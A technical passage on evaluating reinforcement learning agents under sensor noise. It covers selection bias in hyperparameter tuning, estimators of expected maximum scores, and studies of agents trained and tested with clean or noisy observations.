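The usual way to choose the configuration that a tester will hold fixed is to try several and keep the one with the highest score. That score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of configurations tried and partly reflects luck. The configuration that scores highest with one sensor may also do badly with another.

### What a random sample of configurations shows

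Suppose a tester draws 50 configurations at random, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 and discount factors between 0.9 and 0.999, trains an agent with each, and scores all 50 under the same test condition. The median is roughly the score a user gets by picking a configuration from these ranges without tuning. The IQR measures how much the choice of configuration matters, and the maximum is the score tuning can reach in 50 attempts.

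The median depends heavily on the ranges from which the hyperparameters are drawn. If the tester widened the range of learning rates so far that most agents learned nothing, the median would fall sharply but the maximum might hardly change. A user who starts from well-tested default settings will probably beat the median. With only one run per configuration, the IQR also includes differences between seeds, so it overstates the effect of the settings.

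Hyperparameters often have a large effect on an agent's score. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied the hyperparameters of three common algorithms. The worst value of a hyperparameter scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect in each environment, but which ones mattered most varied between environments.

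### How the maximum grows with the number of samples

The chance that at least one of n random configurations is among the best 5 per cent is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40 per cent for 10 configurations, 64 per cent for 20 and 95 per cent for 60. A maximum is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which reports the best score over several seeds, makes the same point: such a maximum estimates neither the average performance nor the highest possible one.

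Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected maximum for every number of attempts up to the number actually made. This needs no extra training. The best of n independent scores is at most x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that one configuration scores x or less. With N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate of F at the i-th score is i/N. The expected best of n is then

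Σ x₍ᵢ₎ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

where the bracket is the estimated probability that the i-th score is the best. For n = 1, every score has the weight 1/N and the result is the mean.

For example, five configurations might score 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. For n = 2, the weights on these scores are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 0.68. For n = 5 it is 0.82, still below the top score of 0.90. The formula treats the n attempts as draws with replacement, so the same score can come up twice, and five draws miss the top score 33 per cent of the time.

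Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever n is larger than 1 and the scores vary. Their unbiased version averages the maximum over all sets of n different scores:

| Number of attempts n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Without replacement | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

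A biased estimator can be the better choice for comparing models. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) later compared three estimators. The two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better, probably because they vary less from sample to sample. Both formulas are unreliable when n is close to N, because the result then depends on a few top scores. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 scores, 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

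The number of hyperparameter configurations tried can change which method scores higher. In one example from *Show Your Work*, a simple text classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network only when fewer than 10 configurations were tried. Omi and colleagues found that tuning often changes the ranking of algorithms for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. Across 49 datasets, for example, IQL overtook BCQ after tuning.

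Both formulas assume that the tester draws the configurations independently. Many tuning programs use earlier results to choose the next configuration, which violates this assumption. In that case the tester can repeat the whole search several times, or at least report how many configurations the program tried.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose n configurations are equally good and the tester measures each with an independent, normally distributed error. The highest measured score then exceeds their shared true score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the error for n = 10, 1.87 for n = 20 and 2.25 for n = 50.

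For example, suppose 50 configurations all have a true mean success rate of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. If the tester trains four agents with each configuration, the standard error of each average is 0.05. The highest average will be about 0.61, though the configuration that produced it is no better than the others.

Real configurations differ in their true means, which reduces the bias. If those means have a standard deviation of 0.10, the measured averages have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.112, and the best of 50 scores about 0.75. Measurement error contributes a fifth of the variance and so, on average, a fifth of the winner's lead of 0.25 over the mean. The search was worthwhile, since the winner's true success rate is about 0.70, but the reported score is 5 points too high.

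Retraining the chosen configuration on fresh seeds and reporting only the new scores removes the selection bias. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, with agents that learn to break into simulated computer networks. They allowed each algorithm 250 tuning trials, took the configuration with the highest final score, and retrained it on five control seeds, which are still too few for a precise estimate.

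Some newer protocols use more runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes 30 trials per method with 20 seeds each, and then 100 new runs of the best configuration on most tasks. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tuning seeds start at 100,000, so they cannot overlap with the evaluation seeds.

When the result is about a configuration, the tester must retrain with fresh seeds. If the user wants to keep one finished agent, retraining would discard the lucky initial weights that are part of it, so the tester should score the same agent again on fresh episodes. A paper that selects the best agent this way shouldn't present its score as typical of the training method.

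Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse tuned configurations perform on new seeds. In one test, agents learned to swing up a two-link arm. DEHB is a tuning program that evolves configurations and trains the promising ones for longer. The next table shows the average cost, so lower numbers are better.

| Tuning seeds per configuration | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
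|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB found the configurations with the lowest cost on those seeds, but their cost was about five to six times as high on new ones. If averages of independent errors fully explained the gap, more tuning seeds should have narrowed it. This mostly happened for random search, but not for DEHB. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each configuration on many seeds makes the search itself harder. They gave every tuning program a budget of only ten full training runs, so these results may not hold for longer searches.

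Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found much smaller effects in supervised learning. They trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and selected configurations on either the test data or separate validation data. Selecting on the test data inflated the scores, but often only slightly compared with other sources of variation. The ranking of models barely changed as long as all of them were tuned on the test data, but comparing a model tuned on the test data with one tuned on validation data was unfair.

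This result is only weak evidence about what happens when the sensor changes. Fregonara and colleagues drew the validation and test data from the same distribution, so configurations that did well on one usually did well on the other. When the sensor changes, a different configuration may be best, and testing with fresh seeds at the sensor accuracy used in training would not show this.

### Three configurations and two sensors

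In the following invented example, a tester trains three configurations with an accurate sensor and tests them with a much noisier one. The scores are success rates, and the middle column gives the scores from a test with a moderately noisy sensor.

| Configuration | Training accuracy | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

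The maximum success rate is 0.95 at the training accuracy, achieved by A, and 0.85 under strong noise, achieved by C. A user who chose the best performer in training would get A, which has a success rate of 0.20 under strong noise. A paper that reported only the maxima would suggest that a well-tuned agent loses 10 points.

Three common selection rules give these results:

| Rule | Choice | Training accuracy | Strong noise |
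|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each column | A for training, C for strong noise | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Training winner, followed across columns | A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Best under moderate noise | C | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Choosing the best configuration in each column requires every configuration's score under the final test condition. Someone who deploys a drone before its sensor wears out doesn't have those scores. The column maximum is still useful as the best known score when calculating a shortfall, but it is not a forecast of the score this user will get. To use it as one, the user would have to know the sensor's future accuracy and be able to simulate it, and then they could also train at that accuracy.

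Selecting the configuration with the best training score uses only information that every deployer has, but the result can depend on tiny differences in that score. With 100 test episodes per agent, each training score in the example has a standard error of over 2 points, so A's 1-point lead over B is mostly chance. Telling success rates of 0.95 and 0.94 apart reliably would take about 8,000 episodes per agent. Since training on the accurate sensor does not fully determine behaviour under noise, the tester should report the strong-noise scores of all configurations that are practically tied in training, which range from 0.20 to 0.85 in the example.

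Selecting hyperparameters at a held-out sensor accuracy, one used neither for training nor for the final test, requires a simulator with adjustable noise but no knowledge of how the real sensor will behave. It works if the candidates rank similarly at the held-out accuracy and in the final test. The Kalman filters discussed earlier show how it can fail. A tester who selected at a noise variance of 1 would pick the filter trained at 0.1 over the one trained at 10, but the filter trained at 0.1 is much worse at a noise variance of 10. Selecting under Gaussian noise also doesn't protect against a constant bias or a wrong scale.

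Using several held-out accuracies makes the choice less dependent on any one of them. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar problem 10,000 times by choosing configurations on some of six environments and scoring them on all six. The conclusions varied notably less when they chose on three environments instead of two. With two environments, choosing with three seeds instead of 100 made the conclusions vary more.

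Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared similar rules for image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They selected models using data from the training domains, from a training domain held out for this purpose, or from the test domain. They call the last an oracle, because a real user would not have the data, and argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for model selection. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends stating which environments are for training and which are for evaluation, and ideally keeping them separate. A cross-evaluation table should therefore come with the selection rule and a note of which columns the tester used for it.

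### The best configuration depends on the noise

The discount factor γ is a hyperparameter whose best value can change with the sensor. It sets the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with discount factors of 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98 (horizons of 1 to 50 steps). They combined each discount factor with observation noise of σ = 0, 0.1 and 1. They trained ten agents per combination, 150 in all, and scored each on 100 new environment seeds.

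Without noise, the longest horizon gave the highest average reward. At σ = 0.1, a shorter horizon could do better, and at σ = 1 the agents failed to learn the task with any discount factor. A tester who tuned the discount factor without noise and used it for every training condition could therefore underestimate how well agents can learn at σ = 0.1.

Lefebvre and Durand explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The bias is the part of the loss that comes from a short horizon, which ignores later consequences and can make the policy worse even if the agent has learned everything else correctly. A long horizon increases the variance because errors in what the agent has learned from limited data add up over more steps. When the agent can't tell states apart, it has less control over where it ends up and differences between states average out, so ignoring the distant future tends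 to do less harm.

Lefebvre and Durand also generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As the number of observations fell, the discount factor needed for the best policy tended to fall too. With a single observation, an agent that considered only the next reward did as well as any other. However, merging states creates a different kind of uncertainty from random noise. In the pole experiment, they kept the other hyperparameters at values recommended for the ordinary task, so part of the effect might disappear if they tuned the learning rate for each noise level.

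*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* gives a similar hint. For a rover that checks rocks with an unreliable sensor, it tried 24 configurations on five seeds each and reran the best on 30 seeds. One hyperparameter, λ, controls how much the algorithm relies on rewards it has received instead of its own predictions. For recurrent agents, the best λ was 0.95 with ordinary observations, but 0.5 or 0.7, depending on grid size, when the observation also listed the latest reading for every rock. The best learning rate was the same. With only five seeds per configuration, some of the difference in λ may be chance.

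A tester filling in a cross-evaluation table can use one hyperparameter configuration for all rows or tune each row separately. Using one configuration isolates the effect of the training noise, but favours the row that the configuration happens to suit. Tuning each row shows what a practitioner could achieve, but the rows then differ in their hyperparameters as well as their training noise. For practical comparisons it is better to tune each row, with the same number of attempts and the same selection rule. If resources allow, running both versions shows how much of the difference between rows comes from tuning.

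Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much an algorithm depends on separate tuning. If s(e, h) is the score of configuration h in environment e, the sensitivity is

Φ = averageₑ [maxₕ s(e, h)] − maxₕ [averageₑ s(e, h)]

The first term is the average score when each environment uses its own best configuration. The second is the average score of the best single configuration across all environments. Adkins and colleagues first rescale the scores so that the 5th percentile in each environment becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.

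The same formula can compare sensors. With the training accuracy and strong noise from the invented example, and without rescaling, the first term is (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90. The best single configuration, C, averages 0.89, so the sensitivity is only 0.01 and one configuration is almost enough for both sensors. But choosing the configuration with the best training score gives an average of only 0.575. The problem in this example is finding C, and a low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the tester can find it from training scores.

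Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to several versions of PPO that rescale observations, rewards or related quantities during learning, which many researchers expect to make tuning easier. In over 4.3 million runs on simulated bodies, the versions that scored higher after tuning were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, so part of their advantage depended on tuning for each environment.

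Selection bias affects this measure too. Suppose 50 configurations are equally good in four environments, so the true sensitivity is zero, and each average score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The first term is too high by 2.25s on average, but the second by only 1.12s, because averaging over four environments halves the error before the tester picks the maximum. The measured sensitivity would therefore be about 1.12s. Running each configuration many times keeps s small, and Adkins and colleagues used 200 runs.

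## What happens when agents trained with clean sensors meet noise

Many noise tests fill in only one row of the cross-evaluation table. Researchers train agents with perfect sensors and then score them with increasingly noisy ones. These tests take little compute because they require no retraining, and they show how far an agent's score falls.

### Current benchmarks

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for running forward. The agent observes 17 numbers, including joint angles and speeds. Gu and colleagues trained PPO on this task for 3 million steps without noise. In the tests they added zero-mean Gaussian noise, either to the observations or to the actions. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed the returns:

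| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on observations | Noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Observation noise of 0.10 cut the return by 84 per cent, and noise of 0.15 cut it by 89 per cent. Percentages are reasonably safe to use here because a return of zero is near the bottom of the scale. Chen and colleagues list a return of −280 for a random policy on a closely related version of the task. Measured from that baseline, the losses are still 80 and 85 per cent.

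Nearly all of the drop in score happens before the noise reaches 0.10, and the next step up lowers the score by only 285 more points. This test has no noise levels between 0 and 0.10. Adding levels such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would show whether the agent tolerates a little noise or fails almost at once.

The re-analysis doesn't report the number of runs or their spread, but some of its results allow a rough estimate of the spread. PPO agents trained with noisy rewards and then tested without noise scored 6,812 and 6,351, both higher than the ordinary agent. Unless noisy rewards really help, separately trained agents may differ by several hundred points or more through chance, which is still much less than a drop of 4,850 points.

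RobustRLlib, the newest large benchmark, provides less evidence about sensor noise than its size suggests. Chen and colleagues released it in October 2026 with 23 algorithms. The main comparison tests 20 of them under 220 altered conditions, such as different gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction, none of which affects the sensors. A smaller comparison tests 16 algorithms with observation noise on Hopper, a one-legged body that has to hop forward.

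That comparison has three settings with random sensor errors, all labelled 0.10 but different in strength. The first uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10. The second uses uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of 0.058. The third scales the noise to 10 per cent of each reading's usual spread, so readings that vary more get larger errors. In two more settings, the errors are chosen to mislead the agent.

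Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment, ATLA-SA-PPO did best across the sensor tests. However, a learned adversary distorts its observations during training, so it does not belong in the clean row. Its lead could have several causes, because it also has a 100-step memory and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

DR-SAC trains with clean sensors while the simulator varies gravity, body shape and motor strength. It performed best in the tests with altered dynamics and in those with delayed actions, but not in the sensor tests.

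The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot model that had learned from demonstrations, not rewards, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the camera images changed them by 13 per cent and cut performance to a third. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

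### How common are such tests?

Wibowo and colleagues mapped eleven studies, none of which tested the observation mechanism. The selection was illustrative rather than systematic, so this absence is not evidence of a gap in the field.

The count also depends on how Wibowo and colleagues classify changes. One of the eleven studies trained agents on camera images and then changed the background colours. They classify this as a change to the starting state, because the scene changed while the camera worked as before. Someone who considers only what reaches the agent's network might have called it a change in observations. The HalfCheetah test is a test of the observation mechanism but is not among the eleven, and researchers had run other such tests years earlier.

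### The shape of the error

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of agent with clean sensors to balance a pole on a cart. Two used the standard algorithms PPO and SAC. The other two used RARL and RAP, which train against adversaries that disturb the machine. The training curves average ten runs, and each test score averages 25 episodes from the same starting position.

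The testers added five patterns of error to the four readings (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole):

| Error added to the readings | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| White noise, fresh at every step | small for all four |
| Impulse lasting two steps | small, even when very large |
| Step, a sudden offset that stays | small at first, then a steep fall |
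| Sawtooth wave | scores soon drop to zero |
| Triangle wave | scores drop to zero even earlier |

Testing with white noise alone would make these agents look robust to sensor error. The difference between noise types is probably due to timing. White noise changes randomly at each step, so it may push the cart one way and then the other, and the cart's inertia smooths this out. An impulse is over before the cart has moved far. With a constant offset, an agent can still balance the pole by settling slightly off centre, where the errors in its readings cancel. A triangle wave keeps moving that resting place, and it pushes in one direction long enough for the cart to follow. This would explain all five results, but tests with faster and slower waves are needed to confirm it.

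The scoring may also overstate how well some agents perform. At each step an agent earns up to 1 point, depending on how close it is to the target, and Glossop and colleagues divide the total by the number of steps the episode lasted. An agent that balances well for 50 steps and then drops the pole can therefore score nearly as high as one that balances for all 250.

Agents designed for robustness had no consistent advantage in these tests. PPO did best under strong white noise on the observations and under step errors. In a supplementary test with uniform sensor noise, WCPG, which trains an agent to improve its worst returns, did best. It beat even a version of PPO trained with randomised pole lengths and masses.

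### Losing to a machine without sensors

In 2023, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared learned agents with a controller that has no sensory input to its movement plan. Each joint follows its own wave:

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the desired joint position, a is the size of the joint's oscillation, φ is its timing relative to the other joints and b is its centre. The phase θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it supports the body. An optimiser adjusts roughly a dozen numbers, and a simple motor controller makes the joints follow the waves.

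The comparison covered five simulated bodies, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, with ten seeds per algorithm and a million training steps for the learned agents. Without noise, SAC beat the oscillators on every body except a swimmer, and PPO performed about as well as the oscillators overall.

Raffin and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to a single reading, the first in the list. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO and ARS, a method that searches for simple linear policies, also got worse, but less than the other learned agents. The oscillators' score stayed the same because they do not use that reading. The pattern was similar when the sensor failed and returned only zeros or a constant value of 5. Random pushes did affect the oscillators, which cannot detect when they have been moved off course.

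### Wrong labels instead of wrong readings

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) kept the raw observations correct and added noise to the events detected from them. Their agents use a *reward machine*, a small diagram of the task's stages. A labelling function takes each observation and outputs events such as "button pressed", which move the machine from one stage to the next. The agent has learned a separate policy for each stage. With a given probability, Nodari and Cerutti removed one event from the function's output or replaced it with a random one.

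In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and then looks for the cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, it sees a symbol, and sometimes an arrow, that tell it which object to fetch. Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents per domain without noise and tested each for 1,000 episodes per noise level. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Reports altered | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
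|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 98.28 | 99.91 |
| 10% | 84.24 | 99.30 |
| 30% | 61.35 | 96.58 |
| 50% | 45.18 | 92.87 |

Most single errors do no lasting harm. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so when 1 per cent of reports are wrong, roughly 30 per cent of episodes contain at least one error in that time, but fewer than 2 per cent of all episodes fail.

The two domains differ in when an error matters. In SymbolWorld, an error matters most when the agent first sees the instruction. If the label is wrong then, the machine moves to the stage for a different object, and the agent fetches that object even if every later label is correct. All the failures in SymbolWorld ended with the wrong symbol. Errors at other times usually have no effect, which is why the success rate falls so slowly. CookieWorld has a less predictable course, and its failed agents ran out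 of their 500 steps.

### Does the clean score predict the noisy one?

An agent's score without noise can be a poor guide to its score with noise. Both groups of reward-machine agents scored 100 per cent without noise, but when 30 per cent of the reports were altered, one group's score fell by 39 points and the other's by 3.

When choosing between algorithms, it matters more whether their ranking stays the same under noise. The ranking mostly holds in *MSK-Bench* (2026), by Ou, Zhang and colleagues, a set of 22 tasks for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. Four algorithms were trained on every task, including two designed for bodies with many muscles, DynSyn-SAC and DepRL. The noise scores in the following table summarise success over a range of noise levels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

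| Algorithm | Success in training environment (%) | Observation noise | Action noise | Altered muscle strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 52.0 | 43.4 | 46.7 | 34.8 |
| DepRL | 48.4 | 38.1 | 53.1 | 39.8 |
| SAC | 12.8 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The agents rank in the same order under observation noise as in the training environment, but the top two swap places under the other two disturbances. The training environment has some noise of its own, so its row does not show strictly noise-free results.

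The agreement also comes partly from how the scores are calculated, because each noise score includes a test at zero noise. For observations, the noise levels are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, and the area under the curve gives the zero-noise test a tenth of the weight. If the result of that test equals the success rate in the training environment, subtracting its contribution leaves SAC with a score of about 3.3 under actual observation noise and PPO with about 3.4. SAC then no longer has a clear lead over PPO, and the only remaining gap is between the two specialised algorithms and the two general ones.

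Noise changed other rankings more visibly. In the tests by Raffin and colleagues, SAC fell from first place to below the oscillators. On the cart-pole, it was slightly ahead of the other agents under small step errors but failed quickly as the errors grew. By contrast, LZ-SAC, which favors simple action sequences, had the best average return at every noise level.

None of these studies calculates a correlation between clean and noisy scores across agents. However, one can be calculated from results that Wibowo and colleagues tabulate from an earlier benchmark, for six methods that learn to control a simulated hand from camera images. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Success in the original scene has a rank correlation of 0.78 with success after a large change of camera position, and −0.38 with success after a strong change of colours.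 Two methods that tied at 86 per cent in the original scene scored 23 and 16 per cent with the moved camera, but 0.6 and 60 per cent with the new colours.

With six methods, even 0.78 could be due to chance, and neither change is random noise. Still, the two values suggest that how well clean scores predict scores under changed conditions depends on what changes.

The correlation between clean and noisy scores also depends on which agents are included. It will usually be high if they range from untrained to expert, because an untrained agent fails with any sensor. It can be much lower among finished agents with similar clean scores, which are the ones a user normally chooses from.

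Measurement error further lowers the correlation between agents' clean and noisy success rates. Suppose the agents' true clean success rates average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the tester flies each agent for 100 episodes. The error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.022, about as large as the real differences between agents. Even if the true clean rate predicted the noisy rate perfectly, the measured correlation would be only about 0.68. A useful study would therefore need many runs of the same algorithm and thousands of test episodes per agent.

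### What a single row leaves open

A score may fall because the agent uses the noisy readings badly or because the noise makes the task harder for every agent. In the tiger table, the agent trained at an accuracy of 0.95 loses 25.9 points when the accuracy falls to 0.65. Its shortfall there is 8.6 points, so the less accurate sensor accounts for the other 17.3. That agent's row alone is not enough to calculate this split.

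A controller without sensors is a useful baseline because its score is the same in every column. The best possible score with any sensor, however noisy, is at least as high, so when SAC scores below the oscillators, it falls short of the best possible score by at least that gap. Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC with noise of σ = 0.2 on the same reading, and this agent coped well. They conclude that the reading is not essential for these tasks and that ordinary SAC had become sensitive to an input it did not need. The noise had hardly made the task harder, so SAC's lower score came from how the agent used the reading.

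The same reasoning helps interpret the HalfCheetah result. Without noise, PPO and the oscillators performed about equally well over the five bodies. If this is also roughly true for HalfCheetah alone, a controller that ignored all 17 readings would score far more than 901, and most of PPO's loss at a noise level of 0.10 was avoidable. Testing the oscillators and PPO in the same simulator would be an easy way to settle this.

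CookieWorld has no such reference. The agents treated every report as true, including improbable ones. An agent that tracked the probability of each stage of the task could discount a report that the cookie had been eaten in an empty room. Nodari and Cerutti propose methods that reason about uncertainty as future work. Until someone tests such an agent, nobody knows how many of the 39 lost points it could recover.

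## What happens when agents are trained with noisy sensors

If noise makes an agent fail, an obvious remedy is to add noise to its readings during training. The results have ranged from large gains to complete failure.

The results differ because training noise changes both which policy is best and how hard that policy is to learn. Let A(σ,τ) be the score, at test noise τ, of an agent trained at noise σ. Let B(σ,τ) be the score at τ of the best possible policy for σ. The agent's shortfall from the best possible score then splits into two parts:

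B(τ,τ) − A(σ,τ) = [B(τ,τ) − B(σ,τ)] + [B(σ,τ) − A(σ,τ)]

The first bracket is the *mismatch*, the loss from using a policy suited to another sensor. It is zero when the training and test noise are the same. The second is the *learning loss*, which arises because the agent didn't find the best policy for its own sensor.

The tiger agents had no learning loss, so their shortfalls came entirely from mismatch. When tested at an accuracy of 0.65, the agent trained at 0.95 scored 8.6 points below the specialist trained at 0.65. If the specialist had lost more than 8.6 points to learning loss, the agent trained at 0.95 would have outscored it. Training with noise therefore helps only if it reduces the loss from mismatch by more than it increases learning loss.

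### A drone trained at three noise levels

Joshi and colleagues trained one drone agent at each of three noise levels: σ = 0, 0.1 and 1.0 metres. Each learned with PPO for 5 million steps, with one to three obstacles per flight. They then tested the agents at noise levels from 0 to 3 metres, with 1,000 simulated flights per level, and repeated the tests with two filters that smooth the position readings. These are the approximate success rates:

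| Training noise | Clean sensor | Test at σ = 3 | Test at σ = 3, better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The agent trained with noise of σ = 0.1 beat the agent trained without noise at every noise level, including zero. Its success rate rose to 76 per cent at σ = 0.5, five times its training noise, then fell at higher noise levels.

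The agent trained at σ = 0.1 also beat the agent trained at σ = 1.0 when both were tested at σ = 1.0. The agent trained at 1.0 never did much better than 50 per cent without a filter, while the agent trained at 0.1 stayed at 56 per cent or above. Because the agent trained at 1.0 had no mismatch at σ = 1.0, the gap there is learning loss. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a little noise made the drone explore more during training, and that strong noise made it hard to find any pattern in the readings.

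The agent trained at σ = 1.0 almost never succeeded with a clean sensor, but its success rate jumped to 50 per cent at σ = 0.3. Cleaner readings may be unfamiliar input, or the agent may rely on noise to get unstuck. With one smoothing filter, the jump came only at a higher noise level, and with the other the agent did badly throughout. Both filters make the readings steadier, so the agent seems to need some jitter. Its network sees only the latest reading, so an unfamiliar sequence is probably not the problem. More likely, the agent gets stuck somewhere and needs a wrong reading to move on.

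Because only one agent was trained at each noise level, the effects of training noise and seed can't be separated. The agent trained at 0.1 had a 12-point lead when tested on a clean sensor. That lead is too large to be chance in the test flights, but two clean-trained agents with different seeds might differ by as much. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap at σ = 3, where one agent succeeded in more than half its flights and the other in almost none.

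### Adding noise to cancel a bias

Joshi and colleagues also shifted the position readings by a constant offset along both axes. The success rate of the agent trained without noise fell to zero at an offset of about 16 centimetres. The success rate of the agent trained at a noise level of 0.1 held steady up to 11 centimetres and then dropped sharply.

Adding random noise to the offset restored much of the lost performance. At an offset of 12 centimetres, noise of σ = 0.1 raised the success rate of the agent trained at σ = 0.1 from 35 to over 70 per cent. At 20 centimetres, noise of σ = 1.2 raised the success rate of the agent trained without noise from zero to over 40 per cent. The agent trained at σ = 1.0 did not benefit.

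The effect also appeared on a real drone, in tests with an offset of 15 centimetres and five flights per setting. The clean-trained agent and the agent trained at 0.1 both failed every flight without extra noise and completed every flight with extra noise of σ = 0.8. At σ = 1.3 they completed one flight between them. The Wilson intervals for the success rate, 0 to 43 per cent for no successes and 57 to 100 per cent for five, do not overlap even with so few flights.

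The geometry of the task suggests why this works. An offset of 15 centimetres on both axes puts the apparent target 21 centimetres from the real one, which has a radius of 10 centimetres, so a drone that hovers at the apparent target will run out of time. Noise makes the drone wander, and it succeeds if it touches the real target even once. If this explanation is right, noise would be of little use to a drone that has to stay on its target, for example to land.

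### The pole that noise-trained agents could not balance

Glossop and colleagues got the opposite result on the cart-pole task. They trained PPO and RAP agents for a million steps at several levels of white noise, then tested each agent at several levels. Agents trained with any observation noise scored close to zero at every test level, including no noise.

Noise outside the sensors did less damage. Noise on the actions during training made no difference except at certain high levels, where scores collapsed. Training with random pushes on the pole lowered scores gradually, but helped slightly when the pushes in the test were also strong.

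The agents trained with observation noise failed even when tested under the same noise, so a mismatch between training and testing does not explain their failure. Agents trained without noise coped well with white noise on their readings, which shows that the sensor was still good enough for the task. The heat maps therefore show that the agents trained with noise hardly learned to balance the pole. They give little evidence of how robust a policy would be if an agent did learn it under noise.

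Glossop and colleagues suspected that the harder conditions needed more training, so they extended PPO's training to 2 million steps. The noise-trained agents still did worse, but Glossop and colleagues tried the longer training only with pushes on the pole, not with observation noise. They suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time.

A supplementary test suggests that agents can become more robust to noise without training on noisy readings. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with clean readings while varying the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart. Under combined observation and action noise, the resulting agents had a typical tracking error between 0.35 and 0.63, depending on how widely these properties varied, compared with 2.53 for ordinary PPO. The ordinary agent's error varied so much (±5.96) that a few bad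 results may account for most of the difference.

### Did the noise prevent learning?

The collapse on the cart-pole led Bordne and Biedenkapp to train SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Mild observation noise during training seriously harmed performance on the quadruped and humanoid, while action noise did so only at higher levels.

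Agents trained with noisy sensors may suffer a *loss of plasticity*, meaning that their networks become less able to learn from new data after fitting early experience too closely. Noise could make this worse because random errors average out over a long training run only if the agent gives early and late experience equal weight. A network that has stopped learning keeps the errors from its first attempts.

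To measure plasticity, they took a network's current outputs, added random offsets to create new targets, and trained a copy briefly on those targets:

plasticity = (error before − error after) ÷ error before

A value of 1 means that the network learned the new targets completely, and 0 means that it learned nothing.

On the quadruped, most runs that ended no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all plasticity, and more noise produced more such runs. But on the walker, the easiest task, noise kept the networks more plastic. Runaway growth in the network's estimates of future reward also contributed to the worst failure, on the quadruped at σ = 0.05, where training never recovered.

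One remedy is to reset the networks to fresh random weights every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored experience. This improved scores on the two harder tasks, although the advantage disappeared on the humanoid at the highest noise level. Because resets do not make a sensor more accurate, part of the damage from noise must have been learning loss wherever they raised the score. Resets did not remove all of the damage, and the rest could come from missing information or other learning problems.

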